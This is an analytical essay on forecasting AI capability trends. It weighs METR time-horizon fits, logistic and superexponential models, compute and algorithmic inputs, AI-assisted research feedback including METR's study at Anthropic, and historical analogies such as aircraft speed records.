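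Ge and colleagues had newer data, but they also penalized errors differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in the horizon itself. On METR's original tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes. A curve that is 20% too low misses GPT-4 by about one minute and Codex-Max by about 35. After squaring, the error for Codex-Max counts about a thousand times as much. The curve could put GPT-2's horizon at 20 seconds instead of two with almost no effect on the total squared error.

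The last few models therefore determine the fit. From April to November 2025, these were o3 (94 minutes), Grok 4 (109), GPT-5 (138) and Codex-Max (173). Plotted in minutes on a linear scale, they lie close to a straight line. A logistic curve is nearly straight around its inflection point, so the best fit puts the inflection point among these models.

Using logarithms here makes statistical sense because ordinary least squares works best when all the points are about equally uncertain, and METR's points are about equally uncertain in proportion to their size. The 95% interval for GPT-4 runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, a factor of four, and the one for Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes, a factor of five. In minutes, the interval for Codex-Max is more than 40 times as wide. Ge and colleagues thus gave by far the most weight to the values METR knows least precisely. Castro and colleagues fitted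 their case counts on a logarithmic scale because a linear one would have given too much weight to later dates.

The choice of fitting method can also favour faster growth. The blogger Valentin2026 fitted METR's data with hyperbolic curves, which reach infinity at a finite date, and got smaller squared errors than with exponentials. He or she suggested that people should perhaps expect something like a singularity soon. A reply, *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model*, attributed the apparently better fit to how the code fitted the curves.

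A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for Ge and colleagues' curve is 6 June 2025. o3, released seven weeks before that date, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released about five weeks after it, had a horizon of 109 minutes. The curve was therefore at roughly 100 minutes at the inflection point, so its ceiling is about 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 289 minutes, was already above this. METR had added it to the chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date of the paper, but the paper's list of models leaves it out. The 95% interval for the estimate started at 110 minutes, so this measurement would have been weak evidence on its own.

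Opus 4.6 did settle the question. METR added the model eleven days after the paper's date, and its corrected horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes, about 3.6 times the ceiling. The horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR excludes the publicly available tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Cutting the 11 hours 59 minutes by 60%, the largest reduction METR considers possible for errors in task length, would still leave nearly five hours. Claude Mythos Preview later reached about 16 hours.

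These later figures come from METR's enlarged set of tasks, so the comparison is not quite fair. GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes on the new set, 55% longer than the 138 minutes measured on the old one. If the ceiling is raised by the same percentage, it becomes about five hours and ten minutes, and Opus 4.6's horizon is still more than twice that.

The fitted curve, with its ceiling of three hours, is therefore wrong. METR's long-run exponential also missed, because it grew too slowly. Starting from Codex-Max and doubling every 207 days, it gives about four hours for February 2026, a third of the figure for Opus 4.6. A forecaster can correct the exponential by shortening the doubling time, but can't rescue the three-hour ceiling that way, because it applies to every later model. These results are not evidence against a much higher ceiling, such as 167 or 1,000 hours.

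### Base ability times reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues had a second argument, which does not depend on that curve. They think AI progress has come from two technologies, one after the other. Base models improved as companies trained them on more data and made them larger, until the cost became prohibitive. Then reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, kept overall progress going. In their model the two contributions multiply:

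horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Both the "base" and "reasoning" terms depend on the model's release date, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The factors γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each term contributes. Ge and colleagues tried logistic curves, exponentials and splines for the two terms, and fitted each version to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks.

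The logistic curve for base ability has its inflection point at 21 November 2024, and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The forecast from these curves stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. The paper compares all the curves by mean squared error. It gives no unit for the errors, but they only make sense in square minutes, since the largest horizon in the data is under three hours.

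| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple logistic | 27 | 5 |
| Base × reasoning, logistic | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Base × reasoning, spline | 512 | 23 |
| Base × reasoning, exponential | 2,875 | 54 |

Ge and colleagues read this as some support for logistic growth, though they concede that the comparison is unfair. It is more unfair than it looks, because they fitted only the simple logistic curve by minimizing the error used to rank the curves in the table. The curve in the last row becomes METR's exponential when γ₂ is zero, so it couldn't fit worse than that exponential if both minimized the same error. Its error is more than eight times as large, which must be due to the fitting method rather than the shape of the curve.

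The date for reasoning is also fragile. It falls more than six months after the last model in the data and is based on at most seven reasoning models. METR warns that in this situation, small changes in the data lead to "wildly different asymptotes".

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about products of logistic curves. Let σ be the standard logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and multiply k copies of it whose inflection points are evenly spaced, a distance α ≥ 2 apart:

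f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Before x = 0, none of the components has reached its inflection point. Each one grows like eˣ, so the product grows like e^(kx), up to a constant factor. After x = kα all of them have levelled off, and f stays between 1/4 and 1. In between,

f(x) ≈ exp( −(α/2) · (k − x/α)² )

The proof bounds each component separately. A component well past its inflection point is close to 1 and no longer contributes growth, while one still far below its inflection point contributes a full factor of eˣ. The growth rate therefore falls from k to k − 1, then to k − 2, and finally to zero. Suppose three technologies each double every 12 months on their own. Multiplied together, they double every four months. The doubling time lengthens to six months when the first levels off and to 12 when the second does, and growth stops when the third does.

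A series of technologies that all level off can look like one long exponential for years. The theorem has a fixed number of curves, whereas Kurzweil, who also stacks S-curves, expects new ones to keep coming. Ge and colleagues recognize this difference and leave it to people who know the field to judge whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

However, the theorem fits the METR data less well than Ge and colleagues suggest. On a logarithmic scale, growth in the product f can only slow down, because each component's growth rate falls from the start, but METR's horizons grew faster after 2023. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted can reproduce this speedup because its reasoning term switches on partway through, but the theorem doesn't include that switch. The theorem therefore shows how a plateau could follow exponential growth without explaining the growth that METR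 measured.

Opus 4.6's time horizon was also well above the prediction of the two-part model, which still agreed closely with METR's exponential in February 2026. The two-part model's prediction of a plateau from mid-2026 has not been properly tested, because METR's chart is unreliable above 16 hours.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They say that they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and that continued exponential growth is plausible. They also say that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it because there were so few models. Yet they write in the abstract that the data do not support exponential growth, and they conclude that growth is "plateauing or possibly linear", which is a much stronger claim than that a plateau is plausible.

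The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) later accepted a version as a position paper, and the title changed from a question to a statement, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract repeats that a logistic fit to METR's "current data" has its inflection point in the past, but does not mention Opus 4.6 or any other later model. It also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts, which is reasonable, and the paper's own curve is a good example of why they are needed.

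### Four curves through the same points

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) provides the best support for the claim that the data are inconclusive. Like Nguyen and Fithian, Moss estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. His Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and uses the data to narrow that range. He tried four curves for how ability changes over time. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in hours, a quadratic curve gives superexponential growth, a power law can bend either way, and an S-curve gives ability a ceiling.

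All four fit METR's enlarged data about equally well. Their scores on a standard measure of predictive accuracy differ by at most about six points, and their predicted success rates match the actual ones almost equally closely. But they differ on when a given 50% horizon is reached. The table gives Moss's average dates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
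|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Some forecasters use a 125-year horizon as the threshold for the arrival of an automated coder. Moss's data predate Mythos Preview, so the forecast dates matter less than the gaps between them. The straight line and the quadratic reach a one-month horizon ten months apart, and a 125-year horizon two years and seven months apart. The S-curve almost never reaches either horizon.

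Each interval in the table is valid only if its curve is the right one. The interval for the straight line is 14 months wide at the one-month horizon, and it ignores the possibility that ability levels off first. A forecaster who publishes only that interval leaves out the largest source of uncertainty. Moss writes, "Your priors rule here". He also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the data hardly changed his initial guess of that date.

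One of METR's researchers replied that including the older models, back to GPT-2, would probably shift the comparison towards the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. Moss repeated the analysis with all the data. The differences between the curves shrank to at most about three points, and a visible kink appeared that no single smooth curve followed well. In a follow-up, Korenblit fitted two straight lines joined at a break, which the fit placed in early 2024. When he weighted the broken line and the single straight line to give the best combined predictions, the broken line got 64% of the weight, which he called a lean and not a clear win.

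Moss's power law is some evidence that past growth was accelerating rather than slowing. The data provide little evidence about a ceiling, because an S-curve can match the same growth and level off later.

He also claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because the hardest tasks of a given length pull the average success rate down. If the trend is a straight line, this correction would delay a one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months. METR's researchers dispute this claim, and one of them had built a similar Bayesian model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Whoever is right, such a correction moves the line up or down and does not help identify its shape.

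### What a good fit is worth

METR's original exponential fit has an R² of 0.98, which people often quote as if it confirmed the curve. R² here is the share of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons that the fitted line accounts for.

Data from a logistic curve can closely fit an exponential trend. For example, 15 evenly spaced points on a perfect logistic curve could start 12 doubling times before the inflection point and end two after it. They would cover 11.7 doublings, about the same range as METR's horizons from GPT-2 to o3. A straight line through their logarithms has an R² of 0.988. By the last point, the curve has reached 80% of its ceiling and has only a third of a doubling left, but the line keeps rising without limit.

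The high R² comes mostly from the wide range of the data. Over 12 doublings, any line that rises at roughly the right average rate accounts for nearly all of the variation, and an error of one doubling at the end barely lowers R². The choice of models also raises it. A frontier chart includes a model only if it beat the earlier ones, so the points can never go down, and a dozen numbers that only go up will usually lie fairly close to some rising line. Whether the last few points fall below the line is more informative, though with three or four points this is also weak evidence.

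An out-of-sample test is harder to pass. The forecaster fits each curve to the early data only, predicts the later data, and measures the errors. A curve with more adjustable parameters always has an advantage on the data used to fit it, because it can bend to follow the noise, but this flexibility often makes its predictions of new data worse. For example, METR's regression estimates a separate slope β for each AI model, but when METR left out whole groups of similar tasks and predicted the results, a single slope for all models did better.

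Epoch AI tested growth curves in this way on METR's horizons, the ECI and two other measures. It fitted eight curves to the data up to a cutoff, initially January 2024 for METR's horizons, and used them to predict the results of models released in the following months. It then repeated the test, moving the cutoff forward one observation at a time. It judged the curves mainly by their error over six months. On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

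This is much better evidence than R² that progress sped up. But none of the eight fits has a ceiling. Epoch AI constrained the curved fits to accelerate, so only the two with more than one straight line could have shown growth slowing. Even a slower line rises without limit, so the test provides little evidence for or against a plateau.

Adding a logistic curve would be worthwhile, but it would only help test for ceilings close to the data. The predictions of a logistic curve with a three-hour ceiling failed within weeks. A curve with a 1,000-hour ceiling is almost identical to an exponential until horizons reach hundreds of hours, so we can't tell the two apart by testing today's models.

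### What to assume about the end of a trend

If the points can't show where growth will stop, a forecaster has to get the answer from somewhere else. Astral Codex Ten recommends working out what causes the trend, and for people who know nothing about the causes it offers a default called Lindy's Law, by which a process will on average last about as long again as it has lasted already. The essay uses a version in which a trend that has lasted a years has this chance of ending within the next x years:

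x / (a + x)

If the AI trend began in 2019, it is seven years old, and its chance of ending within two years is 2/9, or 22%. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would take 13.5 months to grow from 16 hours to one month, and the chance that the trend ends before then is 14%.

The rule supports the critics more than the essay says. Under it, forecasters count a trend's age from its last change, and both Korenblit and Epoch AI find a change in 2024. By this rule, a trend that is two and a half years old has a 31% chance of ending within 13.5 months and a 44% chance of ending within two years. The trend could also end by accelerating again, so these are not the chances of a plateau.

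Forecasters also know more than the rule assumes. They know roughly what data centres cost and how fast companies are building them. They know much less about how long researchers will keep finding new training methods, and Ge and colleagues' plateau depends on that.

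## What drives the trend: inputs and AI-assisted research

A trend supports a longer forecast when forecasters know its causes. A forecaster who knows only that time horizons double every four months can't tell when the doubling will stop. If the horizons double because AI companies buy several times as much computing power every year, the forecaster can ask how long the companies will be able to afford it and what will happen to the horizons when they can't.

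AI companies use more chips, money, staff and data every year, and steady growth in these inputs could explain an exponential trend. They also use AI systems for more and more of their research. If this brings the next generation of AI sooner, and that generation speeds up research further, growth could become superexponential.

### Compute and algorithms

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain AI capability mainly by two quantities. Training compute, T, is the number of calculations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency, A, rises when researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so halving the compute needed doubles A. Capability depends on the product A · T, known as effective compute. The table gives the growth rates they collected from earlier research. Pretraining is the first stage of training,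 in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 4–5× since 2010, with little data after 2024 |
| AI chips | 3.3× |
| Algorithmic efficiency in pretraining | 3× |
| Algorithmic efficiency in all stages of training | 3.5× to 10× |
| Staff of the leading companies | 2–3× |
| AI companies' revenue | about 3× |

ECI scores rise by about 6.5 points whenever effective compute grows by a factor of e, or 2.72. The expected progress is therefore

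ECI points per year = 6.5 · ln(yearly growth of T × yearly growth of A)

With compute growing 4.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold each year, the calculated gain is 6.5 · ln 13.5, or about 17 points a year. Epoch AI measured 14 points a year from late 2024.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because compute was growing about as fast before 2024, when progress was much slower. Something else must have caused the acceleration that came with reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that in the same few months, companies let models use more compute while answering, relied more on reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, shows no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such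 limits. That would explain the difference, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for this measure and could have missed a change.

None of these growth rates can last. If the AI industry earned $50 billion this year and tripled its revenue every year, its annual revenue would reach $109 trillion in seven years, close to the present output of the world economy. Growth could end much sooner, because investors rather than customers fund most of AI companies' spending. Cunningham and colleagues also mention electricity as a possible constraint.

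Training compute has also been growing faster than the supply of chips. This can continue for a while, since only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. But if the company's compute grows in step with the number of chips, that share will reach 100% in a little over seven years, after which training compute could grow no faster than the supply of chips.

Outsiders know less about data than about the other inputs, because companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on it. Some researchers expect a shortage of high-quality data to hold models back. Others argue that most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less serious.

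### What a slowdown in compute would do

The ECI formula can also show how slower compute growth would affect time horizons. In the table, five ECI points again equal one doubling of the 80% horizon.

| Scenario | Compute per year | Algorithms per year | ECI points per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 4.5× | 3× | 16.9 | 3.5 months |
| Only compute slows | 2× | 3× | 11.6 | 5.2 months |
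| Both slow in proportion | 2× | 1.7× | 7.8 | 7.7 months |
| Compute stops growing, algorithms keep improving | 1× | 3× | 7.1 | 8.4 months |

Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon would have to double 5.4 times to reach a working month. That would take 19 months if growth continues at the same pace, and almost 42 months if compute growth and algorithmic progress both slow.

There are good reasons to expect compute growth and algorithmic progress to slow together. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into work other than final training runs. Some algorithmic improvements also help mainly large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining is 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. In 2025, Parker Whitfill, a co-author of their paper, and other researchers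 projected METR's time horizons assuming that algorithmic progress depends on compute in this way. They found that a one-month horizon could arrive years later than it would if the trend simply continued.

Past data can't show how much algorithmic progress would slow if compute stopped growing, because compute, staff and spending have all grown together.

### AI 2027 and the shrinking doubling time

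In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its scenario AI 2027 with a forecast of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do the coding in AI research much faster and more cheaply than people. The simpler of the group's two models extends METR's 80% horizons, starting at 15 minutes with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, expected a superhuman coder once the horizon reached about ten years, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic expected one at a month and a half. Both gave roughly 40% probability to an exponential curve and 40% to a superexponential one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

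Let H₀ be the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time, and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the one before. Rearranging the formula for superexponential growth gives the horizon after time t:

H(t) = H₀ · (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T₀/α. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that happens after 45 months if α is 10% and after 90 months if α is 5%. All three curves in the table start at 15 minutes.

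| Months later | α = 0 (exponential) | α = 5% | α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.7 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 17 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 249 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | 2,900 hours | infinite |

After a year, the three curves are too close to distinguish with METR's measurements. Two years later, one is at about a week and a half of full-time work and another at about five years. The choice of α therefore largely determines the forecast date. The original AI 2027 model fixed α at 10%, with no range of uncertainty.

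The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model in June 2025. One objection is that the date when the curve becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon. With α at 10%, a horizon that starts at 15 minutes reaches a working month after 28 months. A horizon that starts at 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter, gets there only 16 months later. A Reddit user put 15 nanoseconds into the full simulation, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. A defender can say that the curve is only an approximation for the next few years, but then the forecasters need evidence that the approximation is good.

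titotal found the evidence for 10% thin. This number did not represent AI speeding up AI research, which the model added separately, even to the curve labelled exponential. The forecasters argued instead that going from week-long tasks to year-long ones takes fewer new skills than going from an hour to a week. They also pointed to METR's faster doublings in 2024 and to the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it. titotal answered that the shorter delay works against them. If GPT-4 waited seven months for release and Grok 3 only one, a chart of release dates makes progress look faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove that argument.

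The model also matched past progress poorly. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. They fit the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

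The forecasters preferred their more complicated model, which starts from the date when AI systems match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. In their write-up, they fitted a logistic curve to RE-Bench scores to estimate that date, but their simulation used dates they had chosen themselves. titotal called this a falsehood but later apologized, because a table in the write-up listed the chosen dates.

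Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, paid titotal a $500 bounty and promised to fix several mistakes and unclear passages. They stood by their main conclusion that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and challenged critics to produce a better forecast. Lifland had drafted a revised model before the critique came out. It gave α a range of values and moved his preferred median to 2030. titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

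Challenging critics to produce a better forecast doesn't answer their criticism. titotal recommended plans that would work under many dates, which doesn't require a rival model. Lifland replied that choosing such plans still requires a rough idea of how likely the various dates are. He is right, but the AI 2027 simulation appeared to offer much more than a rough idea. The group's next model, from December 2025, had the same weakness. When one reader set it so that horizons grow exponentially with effective training compute, an automated coder didn't arrive until 2042.

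In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve of this family to nearly two thousand years of estimates of the world's population:

population = 1.79 · 10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The fitted curve for world population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. It matched past data well and stayed fairly close for decades, giving 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion. For 2010 it gave almost 11 billion, four billion too many. On 13 November 2026 there were a little over eight billion people. The growth rate had peaked in the 1960s and then fallen as people had fewer children. For centuries before that, a larger population had gone along with faster growth, and nothing in the data showed when that would end.

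### How strong the feedback has to be

A curve can describe a speedup without explaining it, whereas Cunningham and colleagues start from the explanation. They ask when AI progress would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep speeding up even if companies added no more staff or compute. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three numbers:

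s = (return to research) × (capability gained from better algorithms) × (research gained from capability)

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both roughly triple every year, so the return is about 1. The capability gained is 6.5 ECI points for each factor of e in algorithmic efficiency. The third number is the proportional increase in research productivity from one more ECI point. The acceleration sustains itself if s, the product of these three numbers, is above 1. This requires each ECI point to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

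Cunningham and colleagues estimate the increase at around 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on engineers' reports of their own productivity. This makes s about 0.6, which is too low for a self-sustaining acceleration. They stress that the calculation is very rough and that the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

Other published estimates would change the answer. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. If research effort grows fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%. Growth that fast is also possible, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. The data therefore don't show which side of the threshold the companies are on.

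A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. Suppose staff and compute keep growing at a constant rate. Each unit of progress then causes a further s units, which cause s² more, and so on, for a total of

1 + s + s² + … = 1 / (1 − s)

With s at 0.6, progress eventually settles at 2.5 times the speed it would have without the loop. On METR's logarithmic chart, the line would bend upwards and then straighten. The curve would stay superexponential only if s rose above 1 and stayed there.

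The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research can weaken, even if it is strong at first. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute to a tenth reduces the total by 45%. Eliminating it reduces the total by half, and AI can't go further until it learns to improve the other process. AI might also get better at tasks with quickly checkable results, such as making code run faster, without improving much at other work. Algorithms would then improve ever faster, with little effect on the wider economy.

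Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, considers the loop much weaker, estimating that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts s between 0.1 and 0.2. His reasons include diminishing returns and the growing resources needed to maintain the same pace. He admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His chart of the loop's strength cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who estimate that the loop falls short of the threshold by a factor of only about 1.7. Much of the disagreement is therefore about numbers that AI companies could publish, such as how they divide their research spending between people and compute.

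Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* objects that putting more AI agents on a problem also increases repetition and wasted work. It predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds to the case for stronger feedback by modeling a loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simulation with software research fully automated and 5% of research in other sectors automated, growth becomes infinite within six years. But the simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so it doesn't show whether or when AI will reach that point. In a METR (2026) note, two researchers who co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues write that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. They find none of the evidence for particular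 bottlenecks overwhelming.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

The best direct evidence about feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. If the time horizon doubled every four months at the earlier pace, it would double every two at the new one. Going from 16 hours to a working month would then take seven months.

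The figure comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Part of the evidence comes from unreleased models, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three whose training finished between July and October 2026. Anthropic's previous estimate, which did not include the newest of these models, was 1.7.

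Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this figure is lower because Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real, or because other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that its index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration.

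METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff estimated a far larger effect from AI. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because a company can speed up much less than its individual employees do. For example, researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish.

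Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR writes that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster.

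METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

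The study makes a very weak feedback loop less plausible. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed, measured on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, a lasting speedup of 1.7 corresponds to an s of about 0.4, while the highest s in Naam's range corresponds to a speedup of only 1.25. Naam could still be right, because at the low end of METR's range AI would contribute a factor of only 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2, which is within his range. A sudden improvement in AI tools can also push progress above its long-run rate for a while, and a year of data is too short to tell whether the speedup will last.

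The study also does not show that s is above 1. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, which leaves room for further acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also put AI's contribution at 1.7 and calculated that this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The group also gives a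 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The group used several methods, most of which give dates in the second half of 2027. The latest date, mid-2028, comes from an exponential fitted to employees' reports of their own productivity. The earliest, February 2027, comes from the group's own model, restricted to simulated futures that match METR's estimate of AI's contribution.

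That early date deserves the least weight. Even with the settings of its most optimistic forecaster, the model's probability that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November 2026 was below 4%. METR's estimate may be too high, or the model may be wrong. Keeping only the futures that match the estimate assumes that the estimate and the model are both right, and that AI research is speeding up unusually fast. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that something in the model was probably wrong, but they could not establish what.

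The other methods make weaker assumptions about feedback, but they don't provide independent confirmation, because several rely on the same recent acceleration or on the same kind of self-reports that METR considers weak evidence. The forecasters say that METR's study influenced them more than any other single source. If the true speedup is closer to 1.3 than to 2, much of the reason for revising the forecasts disappears.

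## Comparisons with physical progress

Both critics and defenders of AI extrapolation appeal to the history of technology. Critics cite aircraft, whose top speed rose for some 60 years and then stopped rising. Defenders cite solar power, which kept growing long after official forecasters expected it to level off. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the main disputes about AI's future are philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, more than about AI itself. This is partly right, since anyone can pick the precedent that suits them. But the older trends have been running for decades, so we can check where an extrapolation would have gone wrong, and often why.

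### Sixty years of faster aircraft

The Wright brothers estimated the airspeed of their first flight, in December 1903, at 31 mph, or 50 km/h. In May 1965 a Lockheed YF-12A flew at 3,331 km/h. The constant growth rate that connects the two, over 61.4 years, is

ln(3,331 / 50) / 61.4 ≈ 0.068 a year

or a doubling about every ten years. Extending it by another 61.5 years, to late 2026, gives

3,331 · e^(0.068 · 61.5) ≈ 220,000 km/h

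An aircraft at the forecast speed would cover the Earth's circumference in 11 minutes, but anything faster than about 40,000 km/h escapes the Earth's gravity. The actual record is still the 3,530 km/h that a Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird reached in July 1976, so the forecast is more than 60 times too high. It was already too high by a factor of two in 1976.

A line through two points shows nothing about the path between them. The official records in between look like this:

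| Period | Record at start and end (km/h) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1906–1913 | 41 to 204 | 3 years |
| 1913–1939 | 204 to 755 | 14 years |
| 1939–1955 | 755 to 1,323 | 20 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1,323 to 3,331 | 7 years |
| 1965–1976 | 3,331 to 3,530 | 135 years |
| 1976–2026 | 3,530 to 3,530 | no growth |

In 1955 the slowdown looked like the upper half of an S-curve. The next year a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke the record by more than 300 mph. According to *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, a case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, the record had risen by an average of 16 mph a year until then and rose by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. Extending the exponential drawn from the Wrights to 1955 by another ten years would have given a forecast of about 2,450 km/h, a quarter too low. The same method failed completely when applied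 in 1965.

Lindy's Law, which Astral Codex Ten suggests for people who don't know what causes a trend, would not have helped much. In 1965, when the trend was 61 years old, the rule would have given a 15% chance of it ending within 11 years. Counting from the change of pace in 1956 raises this to 55%. One case chosen with hindsight can't refute a rule about averages, but it does support dating a trend from its most recent change of pace.

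### Heat, and a shortage of buyers

Astral Codex Ten describes the airspeed record as the product of three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. On this account, progress stopped because the last generation reached its limits at about 3,500 km/h and nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop another.

The physical cause is mostly heat. Air that an aircraft brings to a stop against its nose warms up by roughly

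ΔT = v² / (2c)

where v is the speed and c the heat capacity of air, about 1,005 joules per kilogram and degree. At the Blackbird's record speed of 981 metres a second, the rise is nearly 480 degrees, which takes the thin air at high altitude from −56 °C to over 400 °C. At twice the speed the rise is about four times as large, enough to bring titanium, the Blackbird's main material, close to its melting point.

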